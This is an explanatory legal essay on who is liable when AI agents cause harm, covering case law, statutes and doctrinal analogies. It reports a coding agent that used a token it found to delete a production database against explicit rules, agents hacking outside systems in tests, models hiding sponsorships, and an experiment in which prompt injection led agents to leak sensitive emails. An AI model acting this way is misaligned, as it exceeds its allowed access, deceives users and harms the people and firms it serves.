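# Legal duties of operators who deploy and control AI agents

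## Who is the operator of an AI agent?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools and acting on outside systems. Companies now run agents that buy goods, answer customers, write code and move money, often without an employee checking each step. The operator of an agent is the company that puts it to work, sets its task and permissions, and can stop it. If the agent orders the wrong goods or wipes a supplier's files, the operator is the obvious party to hold responsible, though other companies have usually shaped the agent too. The operator's duties come partly from recent statutes on AI and partly from much older rules on ownership, representation, defective goods and carelessness. Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, a lawyer's summary of a 2026 statement of English law, that very few AI liability cases have reached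 the courts, so judges have had little chance to apply the older rules to AI.

### From chatbot to agent

An AI agent makes changes itself, whereas a chatbot produces text and a person decides what to do with it. In an example from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, a customer service chatbot can tell a customer where an order is, while an agent can process a return using the shop's other software.

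*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) gives a typical request: "book me a flight home that gets in before my daughter's recital". Suppose a traveller types it into an agent that a travel company runs. The agent consists of a language model, a set of tools and a program that coordinates them, called a wrapper or scaffolding. The wrapper sends the model the request, the travel company's standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with a plan and a first tool call, which looks up the time of the recital in the traveller's calendar. The wrapper runs the call and returns the result to the model, which then searches for flights, chooses a fare and calls the payment tool. The wrapper submits the traveller's stored card details and the airline issues a ticket. A chatbot would only have listed flights, but the agent has spent the traveller's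 money and committed them to a contract with an airline, and nobody reviewed the fare before payment.

The most important feature for the law is that the human sets the goal but the agent chooses the steps. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes goal autonomy, which stays with the human user, from solution autonomy, the agent's freedom to work out the means. The traveller asked for a flight home, but no human picked the airline, fare or refund condition. If one of them turns out badly, there may be no human decision to point to.

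Lawmakers have not settled on a definition of an AI agent. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the EU's AI Act does not define agents separately, but its definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are broad enough to cover them. A company therefore gains nothing under the Act by arguing that its software is not an agent. In the United States, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in 2026 would cover consumer-facing programs that plan, act and use tools on their own to complete a task, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025) treats software as more of an agent the vaguer the goals it can work from, the wider its range of actions, and the better it adapts to changing circumstances. That seems right, and it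 means a company may gradually become the operator of an agent by adding tools to a chatbot and removing approval steps.

### Developer, operator, user, third party

The developer builds the model or the agent product. The operator deploys the agent. The user gives it instructions through a service that someone else operates, and a third party is anyone else whom the agent deals with or harms. In the flight booking example, an AI laboratory developed the model, the travel company is the operator, the traveller is the user and the airline is a third party. In practice, more parties are often involved. The English statement that Whittaker summarises also lists data providers, separate developers of the model and of the application, and hosting suppliers.

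One company can hold several of these roles. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) opens with OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent released in January 2025 that orders groceries and books restaurants. OpenAI built the agent and ran the service, so it was both developer and operator, and a subscriber who ordered groceries was the user. The travel company would also hold two roles if it wrote its own wrapper around a licensed model. It would be both operator and developer of the agent, though not the developer of the model.

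A company's role can also change over time. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* explains that a company using a high-risk system takes on the developer's obligations if it changes the system substantially, and that a model maker's compliance work does not cover an agent that a customer builds on the model. A company does not become an operator, which EU law calls a "deployer", just by paying for work done with AI. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* gives the Commission's example of a client that is not a deployer, a business that commissions an advert from an agency and has no say in how the agency uses AI.

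Inconsistent labels cause confusion. The AI Act calls the developer of a system its "provider". Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for the intermediary that adapts a model to a particular use, and "user" for the bank or insurer that runs it. A bank that sets an agent's tasks and can switch it off is an operator, whatever a contract or statute calls it.

### Who controls what

The definition of an operator turns on control, and several companies usually share control of an agent.

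| What shapes the agent | Who usually sets it | Effect on the flight booking |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's replies | Developer of the model | How reliably the model reads a fare's conditions |
| System instructions, standing text that the user does not see | Builder of the agent product, often the operator | Whether partner airlines come first |
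| Tool permissions | Operator, sometimes together with the user | Whether the agent can charge a card without asking |
| Hosting, the computers and software that run the model | Cloud company or model host | Which filters apply, and how quickly someone can halt a run |

The traveller sees none of this. Cheong and colleagues cite tests by Wu and colleagues of 23 language models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. In work surveyed by The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Christina Lee calls the developers who design and market agents "shadow principals" because they keep influencing an agent that is supposed to work for someone else.

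Outsiders can also take some control of an agent. Anyone who can place text where an agent will read it can try to plant instructions there, a technique called prompt injection. Cheong and colleagues describe an experiment by Shapira and colleagues in which agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal data, such as bank accounts and medical records, after someone other than the owner framed a request as urgent. The operator had given the agents access to the mailbox, the developer had trained the model to be responsive, and an outsider had supplied the instruction, so all three were arguably "the party in control" of the disclosure.

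Knowledge of an agent's risks is divided among several parties, as control is. Reed and colleagues observe that developers know their models' failure modes but not how customers will use the models, while the firm that runs the agent knows the use but may never hear of the failure modes. Some risks arise only when a particular failure mode and a particular use combine. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that a model's developer cannot fully anticipate risks that depend on the agent's tools and operating environment, so some of the work of managing risk has to happen in deployment. Other risks, such as a model reproducing sensitive training data, are easier to fix once in the model than separately in every product.

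*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register of who holds each layer of a system, so that liability for a failure can fall on the party in control of the layer that failed. This requires someone to trace the failure to a layer, which the mailbox experiment suggests will often be hard. Soder and colleagues would shift responsibility from users towards developers as autonomy rises, on the model of Britain's law on self-driving cars, which shields the person in the driving seat while the car drives itself. The analogy fits consumers better than companies, because an operator picks the agent's tools and can cap its spending, while a passenger cannot reconfigure the car's software. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated firm primarily responsible and add duties for others according to what each contributed, knew and could have prevented. The AI Act distributes regulatory obligations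 along the chain, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds no legal regime that apportions responsibility among model provider, tool operator, deploying company and human reviewer.

### The vocabulary of liability

Companies in the chain mostly divide risk among themselves by contract. A stranger harmed by an agent has no contract with any of them, so they have to rely on tort law, which lets people claim compensation for wrongful harm. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) describes US tort law, which is mainly state law.

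The most common tort is negligence, liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Say the travel company's agent can also write to a hotel's reservation system, and it cancels a stranger's room to make space for its own user. The stranger would have to prove four things:

- **Duty.** The travel company owed the stranger a duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to others.
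- **Breach.** It fell short of that duty, perhaps by letting the agent cancel bookings with no confirmation step.
- **Causation.** The stranger would have kept the room but for that failure, and the link between failure and loss is direct enough for a court to accept. Typically a defendant answers only for injuries it could reasonably have anticipated.
- **Damage.** The stranger suffered an injury that the law recognises.

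Damage is an obstacle for victims of agents. The Congressional Research Service notes that American courts have generally been less willing to hear negligence claims for purely financial loss than for injury or damaged property. The stranger has lost only the price of another room, and many other mistakes by agents also cause purely financial loss.

Under the causation test that Soder and colleagues describe, a reasonable person must be able to anticipate the type of harm. Nobody at the travel company could have predicted that particular cancellation, but a company that gives software the power to cancel bookings can anticipate wrong cancellations.

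Strict liability is liability without proof that the defendant was careless. American law imposes it on commercial sellers of defective products, among others. One reason courts give is that a business can bear or insure against the loss more easily than the person it injures. Vicarious liability makes one party answer for another's wrong because of their relationship. Typically, an employer is liable for a crash its driver causes on company business, even if it hired and trained the driver with care. The employer is ordinarily not liable if the driver was acting outside the job.

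All of these are private duties, which the victim enforces by suing, and any compensation goes to the victim. A regulatory duty is owed to the public, and a public body enforces it with orders or fines. The AI Act's transparency rules, which have applied since August 2026 to agents that interact with people, are regulatory. A company can breach them without anyone losing money, and a fine does not compensate the stranger who lost a room. Regulatory duties can still matter in private lawsuits, because courts consider applicable legal requirements and industry standards when they decide what reasonable care was.

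### Why the agent itself owes nothing

A legal person is an entity that can own property, owe duties, sue and be sued. Human beings and companies qualify. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* says that AI agents do not qualify in any jurisdiction, and describes them as tools whose actions the law attributes to their owners. The practical reasons are that an agent cannot pay damages or appear in court, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* points out.

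Some American states have passed laws saying that AI is not a legal person. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* adds Tennessee, though The Regulatory Review still listed that state's bill as pending in late June 2026. Cullen O'Keefe and several co-authors have proposed that future law place legal duties directly on AI agents without making them persons.

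Every duty in this field therefore belongs to a human being or a company. Whittaker explains that vicarious liability in English law requires a legal person who committed the wrong, so nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system's own acts. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses an AI system.

### Property, representative or product

Lawyers give three main explanations for why a particular company should bear those duties, each based on a different view of what an agent is.

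The first account treats the agent as property, like a vehicle or an animal, and places the duty on its owner or keeper. The keeper is whoever has use and control of the agent, whether or not they hold title to it. On this account, the law limits an owner's rights and attaches duties to ownership.

Agency law, which predates AI, governs people who act for others, such as brokers and sales staff. Applied to AI agents, it would make the operator answerable as the principal, the party that the agent acts for and that has the right to control it. But legal agency requires both sides to consent, according to the definition Kolt quotes, and software cannot consent.

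Product liability law treats the agent as a manufactured product and makes the manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect. A defect is a flaw in design, manufacture or warnings that leaves the product less safe than the law requires. The developer is the obvious defendant, but an operator that builds its own agent may count as the manufacturer.

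## Can a company blame the agent?

The autonomy defence is the argument that a company is not liable for damage done by its AI agent because the agent acted on its own. It sounds plausible because an employer can often avoid paying for a crash that its driver causes outside the job. The crash victim can still sue the driver, but software can't be sued, so a court that accepted the defence could leave someone harmed by an AI agent with nobody to sue. The law firm Venable points out in *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will* that a human agent who goes rogue can be personally liable, whereas a rogue AI agent cannot absorb or share the loss.

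The two most relevant rulings both went against the company. They concern text that software wrote for the public, so they apply to agents only by analogy.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the discount for people travelling after a death in the family. According to the chatbot's reply, a customer who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page of the website that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought outbound and return flights for C$794.98 and C$845.38 and applied for the discount within the 90 days. An Air Canada representative later conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree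 on a refund.

Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims and issued its decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* on 14 February 2024. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including the chatbot, but did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers interpreted this as suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was just a part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

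Moffatt still needed a valid claim, and Rivers found one in negligent misrepresentation, which covers a careless false statement that harms someone who reasonably relies on it. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care as a customer, and it broke that duty by not taking reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada objected that the correct rule was elsewhere on its site, but Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal the relevant ones. Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, and interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02.

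The finding of carelessness rests on little evidence. Air Canada offered no evidence about what kind of chatbot it was using, and Rivers did not examine how the airline had built or tested it. He seems to have inferred carelessness mainly from the chatbot's wrong answer. An airline that produced test records and a history of accurate replies might have done better on this point, though it would still have lost the argument that the chatbot was a separate entity.

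The decision also has little formal weight because it does not bind the courts of British Columbia or courts abroad. The tribunal's mandate is to settle small disputes quickly and informally, Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. The ruling also contains an arithmetic error, as the fares, charges and taxes that Rivers lists come to C$670.88 in damages, C$20 more than he awarded. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian legal commentary, treats the decision as an incremental step from earlier cases on pre-programmed tools. American lawyers, including those at Venable, still cite the decision because US courts have not yet settled how agency law applies to AI agents.

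### Google's search summaries

A German court, the Regional Court of Munich I, considered the matter much more closely when it ruled against Google on 28 May 2026 over AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's AI writes for some searches. The plaintiffs were a Munich publishing house and its subsidiary. When someone typed the publisher's name, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The summary for that search began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices, subscription traps and frequent name changes. According to LG München I (2026), none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other companies that the summary associated them with. The first source listed, a law firm's warning, was not about the publishers.

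Google blamed the websites, saying that it merely displayed other people's information automatically. It did not argue that its AI had acted alone. Under German law, a company can demand that a "disturber" stop unlawfully damaging its reputation, without proving fault. An ordinary search engine counts as an indirect disturber and has to act only once it learns of an obvious violation. The court held that Google was a direct disturber because the summary was Google's own statement. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence the service and the algorithms behind it.

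| Google's argument | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| The summary only passes on what other websites contain | It had its own wording and structure, and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages |
| Users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly | The chance to check a statement does not excuse whoever made it, and a summary that everyone had to check would be far less useful |
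| Google must act only on obvious violations | It could compare the summary with its sources without contacting anyone, and had not done so even after the publishers complained |
| Liability would make AI in search engines impossible | Google offered no evidence for this, and ordinary links already make the web usable |
| The disputed text no longer appears | The algorithms might produce it again, and Google had given no binding undertaking |

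The court also considered how Google's position would affect victims. They could not sue the websites, which had never made the false statement, and Google would have to act only if the falsehood was obvious. That would leave a gap in protection, and the autonomy defence would leave a similar one.

The software's independence counted against Google. The court agreed with the publishers that the summary was Google's own because the AI had compiled it independently. It also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because the opinion in the summary came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction. On this reasoning, the more a system contributes by itself, the harder it is for its operator to blame someone else. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, considers the theory of liability unusual, though not the falsehood itself.

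The ruling is an interim injunction, so it orders Google to stop and awards no damages. The court did not have to decide whether Google had been careless, and it refused to ban two of the statements the publishers complained about. Google was set to appeal, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026).

Four days later, another German court took a different view. In LG Berlin II (2026), a company in a perfume group brought trademark and unfair competition claims over AI-generated search content about imitation fragrances. The court rejected the claims, holding that users understand such summaries as drawn from other websites and that the search company merely provides the technical framework, according to *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) by the law firm Grünecker. The firm thinks the Berlin approach is arguably closer to how AI search works.

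The two courts were applying different areas of law, so both could be right. Their disagreement matters less for agents than for search engines. Users may well attribute a summary to the websites behind it, but when a travel company's agent cancels a hotel booking, the company usually has no outside author to attribute the cancellation to. The exception is prompt injection, where an outsider plants the instruction.

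### California's ban on the defence

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added a section to the state's Civil Code, effective 1 January 2026. Under it, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The rule applies to developers, operators and individual users, and its definition of AI covers both chatbots and agents. A statement from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), suggests that she wrote the bill with chatbots in mind, since the statement mentions cases in which AI coaxed children into self-harm.

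The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The act deliberately preserves every other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability. Defendants can also present evidence about comparative fault, under which a court divides responsibility among parties according to their share of the blame.

Suppose the stranger whose hotel room the travel company's agent cancelled sues in California. The company may not argue that it owes nothing because the agent made the decision alone. It may still argue any of the following:

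- The hotel was overbooked, so the stranger would have lost the room anyway (causation).
- No reasonable company could have anticipated that the agent would cancel other people's bookings (foreseeability).
- The hotel's system accepted a cancellation from someone who had not made the booking, so the hotel should bear part of the loss (comparative fault).

A company can raise the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". The act does not expressly address whether a company could ask the jury to assign, say, 60% of the blame to the agent. Presumably the company could not, since that would bring back the barred defence in a different form.

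Foreseeability is the more serious weakness. A company that cannot blame the agent can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, and this argument is more plausible when the agent is more autonomous. The act gives no test to separate the two arguments. A victim's best reply is that only the type of harm has to be foreseeable. For example, wrong cancellations are foreseeable when an agent can cancel bookings. This reply is weaker when the agent reaches a system that nobody meant it to access.

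### The FTC chairman on "rogue" agents

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, after agents in laboratory security tests had broken into outside systems, he promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" for as long as he is chairman, according to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026). Ferguson argued that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that when AI companies had claimed that a system slipped out of human control, the audit trails (stored records of an agent's instructions and actions) later showed it doing what it had been told.

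Ferguson wants to use existing law before asking for new legislation. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* reports that he also suggested developers should be liable for harm when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that end in hacks. On 30 September a senior FTC official said the agency would demand information and testimony from executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a research group that had investigated incidents for both companies.

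Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, thinks Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails creates a de facto federal standard, under which companies will need logs of who authorised each task and with what permissions. That is a lot to infer from a speech. Brinsa is more careful and notes that no rule, statute or court decision supports the remarks. Still, the remarks indicate that the FTC will probably ask for audit trails first when it investigates an incident.

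Ferguson's description also fits some incidents better than others. Brinsa recounts one from late April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent from the company Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a problem with its login credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the production database, along with the backups, in about nine seconds. The agent broke explicit safety rules that PocketOS had given it, but it stayed within the access it had. The token could delete production data, and the cloud platform did not ask for confirmation. An operator could truthfully say that it forbade the action, and a claimant could reply that the operator left the token where the agent could find it. The claimant's point seems to me the stronger one for a negligence claim,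 though it depends on what a careful company would have known about the token.

Ferguson has also been unwilling to hold a toolmaker liable for everything its tool can do. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake consumer reviews. In his view, the provider of a product with lawful uses is liable only if it knows or should realise that a customer intends to use the product unlawfully. The FTC vacated its order against Rytr in December 2025. Under his approach, therefore, the easiest company to hold liable is the one that gives an agent its instructions, usually the operator.

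### What the victim still has to prove

AB 316 bars an excuse but creates no duty, so the stranger suing the travel company still has to show that the company owed a duty and broke it. In California the duty comes from an older section of the Civil Code, which, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, makes people responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care "in the management of their property or person". In Moffatt's case the duty came from selling a service to a customer, and in Munich the claim rested on German protection of business reputation. If a passer-by had read the chatbot's answer over Moffatt's shoulder, relied on it when booking with another airline and then sued, Air Canada might have won the case, even though its argument that the chatbot was a separate entity would still have failed.

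The ban also leaves open which company is liable. In the hotel example, the AI laboratory developed the model, a contractor may have modified it, and the travel company used it. None of them can use the AI's autonomy as a defense, but each can still blame the others through comparative fault. If the stranger cannot show which of them was careless, a negligence claim can fail even if no one raises autonomy. The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that experts doubt whether US law covers rogue agents.

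State laws that deny AI legal personality, such as those of Idaho and Utah, leave the same gap because they rule out the software as a defendant without settling which person or company is liable instead. Ohio's House Bill 469, proposed in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood, but it would also make the owner or user who directed or employed a system responsible for the harm it causes. Developers would be liable for defects under ordinary product liability principles. Even under this wording, the parties in the hotel example could dispute who is responsible, because the laboratory owns the model, the travel company runs the agent and the traveller typed the request.

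## When is an owner or keeper liable?

Some old rules make people liable for harm caused by an animal or thing they own or control. These rules look useful for AI agents because they don't require the animal or thing to be a legal person. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) point out in *Operational Agency* that the victim of an animal sues its owner or keeper because the law treats the animal as property, and that current law also treats AI as property. But nobody designed these rules for software, and one agent may have several possible owners or keepers.

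### Animals

The common law, the judge-made law of England and most of the United States, treats wild animals differently from domestic ones. Justia's *CACI No. 461. Strict Liability for Injury Caused by Wild Animal* (2003) reproduces California's jury instruction, under which people who own, keep or control a wild animal are responsible for the harm it causes "no matter how carefully they guard or restrain" it. The victim must prove only that the defendant owned, kept or controlled the animal and that it was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The usual justification is that the keeper has brought an abnormal danger into the neighbourhood.

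The Illinois instructions in Illinois Courts' *Animals* (2003) limit the rule to injuries that come from a dangerous tendency that is typical of the species or that the keeper has reason to know about. Under the rule, a tiger's owner would be liable if it mauled a visitor, but probably not if the visitor tripped over it in the dark.

The owner of a domestic animal is strictly liable only if they knew that the particular animal was abnormally dangerous. Otherwise the victim must prove negligence. Many American states have dropped the knowledge requirement for dog bites. Chief Judge Siddoway (2015), in *Jay Rhodes v. Rodney MacHugh*, applied the general rule in Washington State. A ram had injured Rhodes, who argued that its owner should be strictly liable because rams are more dangerous than ewes. Siddoway noted that the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, leaves room for courts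 to treat one sex of a species differently, but the court kept the existing rule.

In England and Wales, the Animals Act 1971 puts liability on the keeper. According to Smith's *Liability under the Animals Act 1971*, the keeper can be the owner or whoever has the animal in their possession, so one animal may have several keepers. The Act's section on *Strict liability for damage done by animals* makes the keeper of a dangerous species liable for any damage it causes, with a few exceptions. A dangerous species is one that is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and whose adults are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained. Exchange Chambers' *Claims under the Animals Act 1971 and how to defeat them* gives the example of an escaped zoo lion, as opposed to sheep that trample a dog walker. For other species, the keeper is generally liable only if they knew about an unusual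 characteristic that made the damage likely or severe.

Lawyers have been comparing AI to animals for at least a decade. In *Digital Analogues (Intro)*, Scherer (2016) suggested treating especially risky systems, such as autonomous weapons, like wild animals, and treating systems that seem harmless or have a good safety record like domestic animals.

It is hard to say what an agent's species would be. Classifying agents by model would group together agents that pose very different risks. The same model can draft emails for one company and manage a production database for another, and only the second agent can delete the database. Classifying agents by their permissions would make more sense, but an operator can change those in minutes, whereas an animal's species is fixed.

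Thousands of companies may run copies of the same agent, so an accident at one can be a warning to all the others, whereas one dog's bite reveals little about other dogs. If courts treated each copy as a separate animal, every operator could claim not to have known of the danger until its own copy caused damage. But treating all copies as one animal might make an operator strictly liable because of an incident it had never heard of. The sensible approach probably depends on what caused the accident. A flaw in the model's weights affects every copy, whereas one company's careless permissions reveal little about other companies' agents.

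Even with a perfect classification, many victims would have no claim. The Illinois instructions, for example, cover physical harm to people or property. They would apply to someone injured by an agent-controlled machine, but probably not to the stranger whose hotel room the travel company's agent cancelled, because that stranger lost only money.

### Lending a car

An owner can also be liable for their own carelessness in handing a thing to someone likely to use it dangerously. American courts call this negligent entrustment. The standard example is lending a car to a friend who is obviously drunk. The victim must show that the owner supplied the car, that the owner knew or had reason to know the friend was likely to drive it dangerously, and that the dangerous driving caused the injury.

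This can apply to an agent in two ways. In the first, the agent is the car and the user is the driver. Suppose the travel company knows that a customer has used its agent to break into hotel accounts, but lets the customer keep using it. A claim over the next break-in would closely resemble an ordinary entrustment claim, although the doctrine traditionally covers physical harm and this victim might have lost only money.

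In the second, the agent is the driver, and the company has entrusted it with a payment card or a password. This is closer to what worries people about agents, but it fits the doctrine less well because the borrower has to be a person. A court could reach much the same result through ordinary negligence by asking whether a careful company would have given this software that access. The comparison is still useful because it focuses on what the company knew. A record of failed tests would matter in the same way as a friend's history of drunk driving matters when someone lends him a car.

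The database deletion at PocketOS would be a borderline case even then, because the coding agent found the access token on its own. Leaving a token where an agent can find it is more like leaving the keys in a parked car, and American courts have disagreed about whether an owner who leaves the keys is liable for harm caused by a thief's driving.

Some states go further and make a car's owner liable even if the owner was not careless in lending it. Under section 388 of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law, the owner is liable for the negligence of anyone who drives with the owner's express or implied permission. Florida's courts have reached a similar result since 1920 by treating the car as a "dangerous instrumentality". California has a comparable statute but caps the owner's liability.

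These laws would not work for agents as written, even though an operator gives its agent permission to act much as an owner lets someone drive. The owner is liable only if the driver was negligent, and an agent cannot be negligent in the legal sense because it owes no duty of care. A legislature that wanted to borrow the rule would have to provide that courts judge the agent's actions as if a person had performed them.

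Under the state rules, a rental company could owe compensation for a customer's crash merely because it owned the car, even though the customer was driving. In 2005, Congress exempted companies that rent or lease vehicles from this liability unless they had themselves been negligent or committed a crime. AI laboratories that license a model to thousands of businesses would presumably ask for the same exemption, and they would have a decent argument. The argument is weaker for a company that runs the agent itself, because it has more control over each job than a rental company has over a customer's driving.

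### The French keeper rule

Article 1242 of the French Civil Code is much broader. It makes people responsible for damage caused by things in their keeping, from lifts to bicycles. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, held in *Jand'heur* (1930) that the victim does not have to prove the keeper was at fault. The keeper can escape liability by proving that an outside event it could neither foresee nor resist caused the damage. The victim's carelessness can reduce the award.

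The test for who counts as the keeper comes from the *Franck* case of 1941. A thief stole a doctor's car and fatally ran over a postman. The court held that the doctor was no longer the keeper because he had lost the use, direction and control of the car. Courts presume that the owner is the keeper unless the owner shows that these powers had passed to someone else. An employee who handles a thing at work does not normally become its keeper, because the employer still directs the employee.

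Under this test, the travel company looks like the keeper of its booking agent. It uses the agent in its business, directs it through standing instructions and permissions, and can switch it off. The traveller also uses the agent and directs it to some extent, but cannot change its tools. The laboratory may own the model without having any say in a particular booking. The test therefore identifies the operator more reliably than ownership does.

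An operator could fairly compare prompt injection to the car theft in *Franck* if an outsider took over the agent's account and locked the operator out. The mailbox experiment described earlier was closer to a stranger giving the driver bad directions, because the outsider only sent a persuasive request and the agents kept running on systems that their owner had set up.

French courts have also found ways to divide the role of keeper. In a 1956 case about oxygen cylinders that exploded during delivery, the Cour de cassation ruled that a lower court could not hold the carrier liable as keeper without first considering whether the carrier could have prevented the explosion. Lawyers used this case to distinguish the keeper of a thing's structure, often its manufacturer, from the keeper of its behaviour. For an agent, the laboratory would be liable for flaws in the model and the travel company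 for how it used the agent. This seems fair to both companies but not to the victim, who would again have to find out whether the model or its use caused the harm.

The rule may not cover AI agents. French lawyers disagree about whether software counts as a "thing", and the justice ministry's 2017 draft reform would have restricted the rule to physical objects. If courts extended the rule to software, it would help victims a great deal, partly because French tort law has no general bar on claims for purely financial loss.

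### Roman masters and the dealings of slaves

Roman law treated enslaved people as property without legal personality, but it let them trade, manage assets and make contracts for their masters' benefit. They made up about 35% of Italy's population by the end of the first century BC, according to *Back to (for) the Future* (Deibel, 2021). A slave's contract created only a "natural obligation", which was binding but could not be enforced in court. A merchant who sold a slave grain on credit therefore needed a claim against the master to enforce payment.

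Mukherjee and Chang describe two such claims. If the master had ordered the purchase, the merchant could sue for the whole debt under the *actio quod iussu*. If the slave had bought the grain while managing a *peculium*, a fund or property the master had entrusted to the slave, the merchant could use the *actio de peculio*, but the master's liability was limited to the fund's value. If the grain cost 1,000 sesterces and the fund was worth 600, the master would owe 1,000 for a purchase he had ordered and at most 600 for one the slave had chosen to make.

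A modern version would let an operator put, say, $600 in an agent's account and limit the operator's liability to that sum unless the operator had ordered the transaction. The first difficulty is deciding what the operator ordered. Someone who asks for "a flight home" has ordered a flight, but perhaps not a non-refundable first-class ticket. Agents usually work from open-ended requests like this, so the most important cases would be the hardest to classify.

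The cap is even harder to defend when the victim is a stranger. The grain merchant chose to deal with the slave and could ask about the fund first, but the person whose hotel room the agent cancelled never chose to deal with the agent. A cap would also reward operators for keeping the account nearly empty. Roman law did not apply the fund limit to wrongs such as theft. It generally let the master either pay for the harm or surrender the slave to the victim, which was a brutal way to treat a human being. Surrendering a copy of an AI agent would be useless because it would not compensate the victim.

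The whole comparison also faces a strong moral objection. Enslaved Romans were people whom the law stripped of rights so that others could profit from their work. Comparing them to software repeats how their owners saw them, and Aristotle had already called slaves animate tools. Deibel writes that slavery was and is immoral, that the comparison does not defend it, and that lawyers should not revive its institutions. This answers the charge of endorsing slavery but does not show why anyone needs the comparison. Limited companies and insurance policies also cap what a victim can recover, and legislators can learn from those without comparing enslaved people to software.

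### Pomeranians, pit bulls, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, has developed the animal comparison into what he calls the Canine Agentic Framework, which he expanded with the law professor Jonathan Zittrain and the scientist Josh Joseph. The framework, which he explains in Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, rates agents on two scales. "Domesticity" is how strongly an agent is tied to a responsible party and how far anyone can control it. "Dangerousness" is how much harm it can do, which rises sharply if, for example, it has access to money.

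| Type | Responsible party | Danger | Weinstock's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Clear | Low | Air Canada's chatbot, which offered a discount that the airline did not want to honour |
| Pit bull | Clear | High | AI systems that a military uses |
| Fox | None | Low | An agent that spread false rumours about someone who had rejected its code for an open-source project |
| Wolf | None | High | An agent that empties a person's cryptocurrency wallet |

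Weinstock's framework clearly shows that control and danger are separate problems. A military system can be extremely dangerous even though everyone knows who runs it. But Weinstock's wolf has no owner to sue, while the wolf in Scherer's comparison to animal law is a pet whose owner is strictly liable. A lawyer who confuses the two comparisons could reach the opposite conclusion about who pays.

The framework also does not specify what a victim has to prove. Calling Air Canada's chatbot a Pomeranian identifies the airline as the defendant, but Jake Moffatt still had to show that the airline was careless, much as someone bitten by a previously gentle dog would have to show that its owner was.

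The agents compared to foxes and wolves may have owners. Somebody presumably started the agent that spread the rumours, and the difficulty could be proving who. Weinstock accepts that he would be responsible for an agent he made, and even for another agent that it created. He worries about chains of agents thousands of layers long, in which nobody can trace the harm to a person, and about forgotten agents that keep running, which he compares to stray dogs. Tracing such agents to their operators is a separate problem from deciding what a known operator owes.

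Another weakness of the comparison is that agents follow detailed instructions. A dog owner can train a dog but cannot give it a written list of permitted actions. If a company tells its agent to send false invoices and the agent sends them, the company should pay because it gave the order, and animal law isn't needed to reach that result. The comparison is more helpful when an agent departs from its instructions, as the coding agent at PocketOS did.

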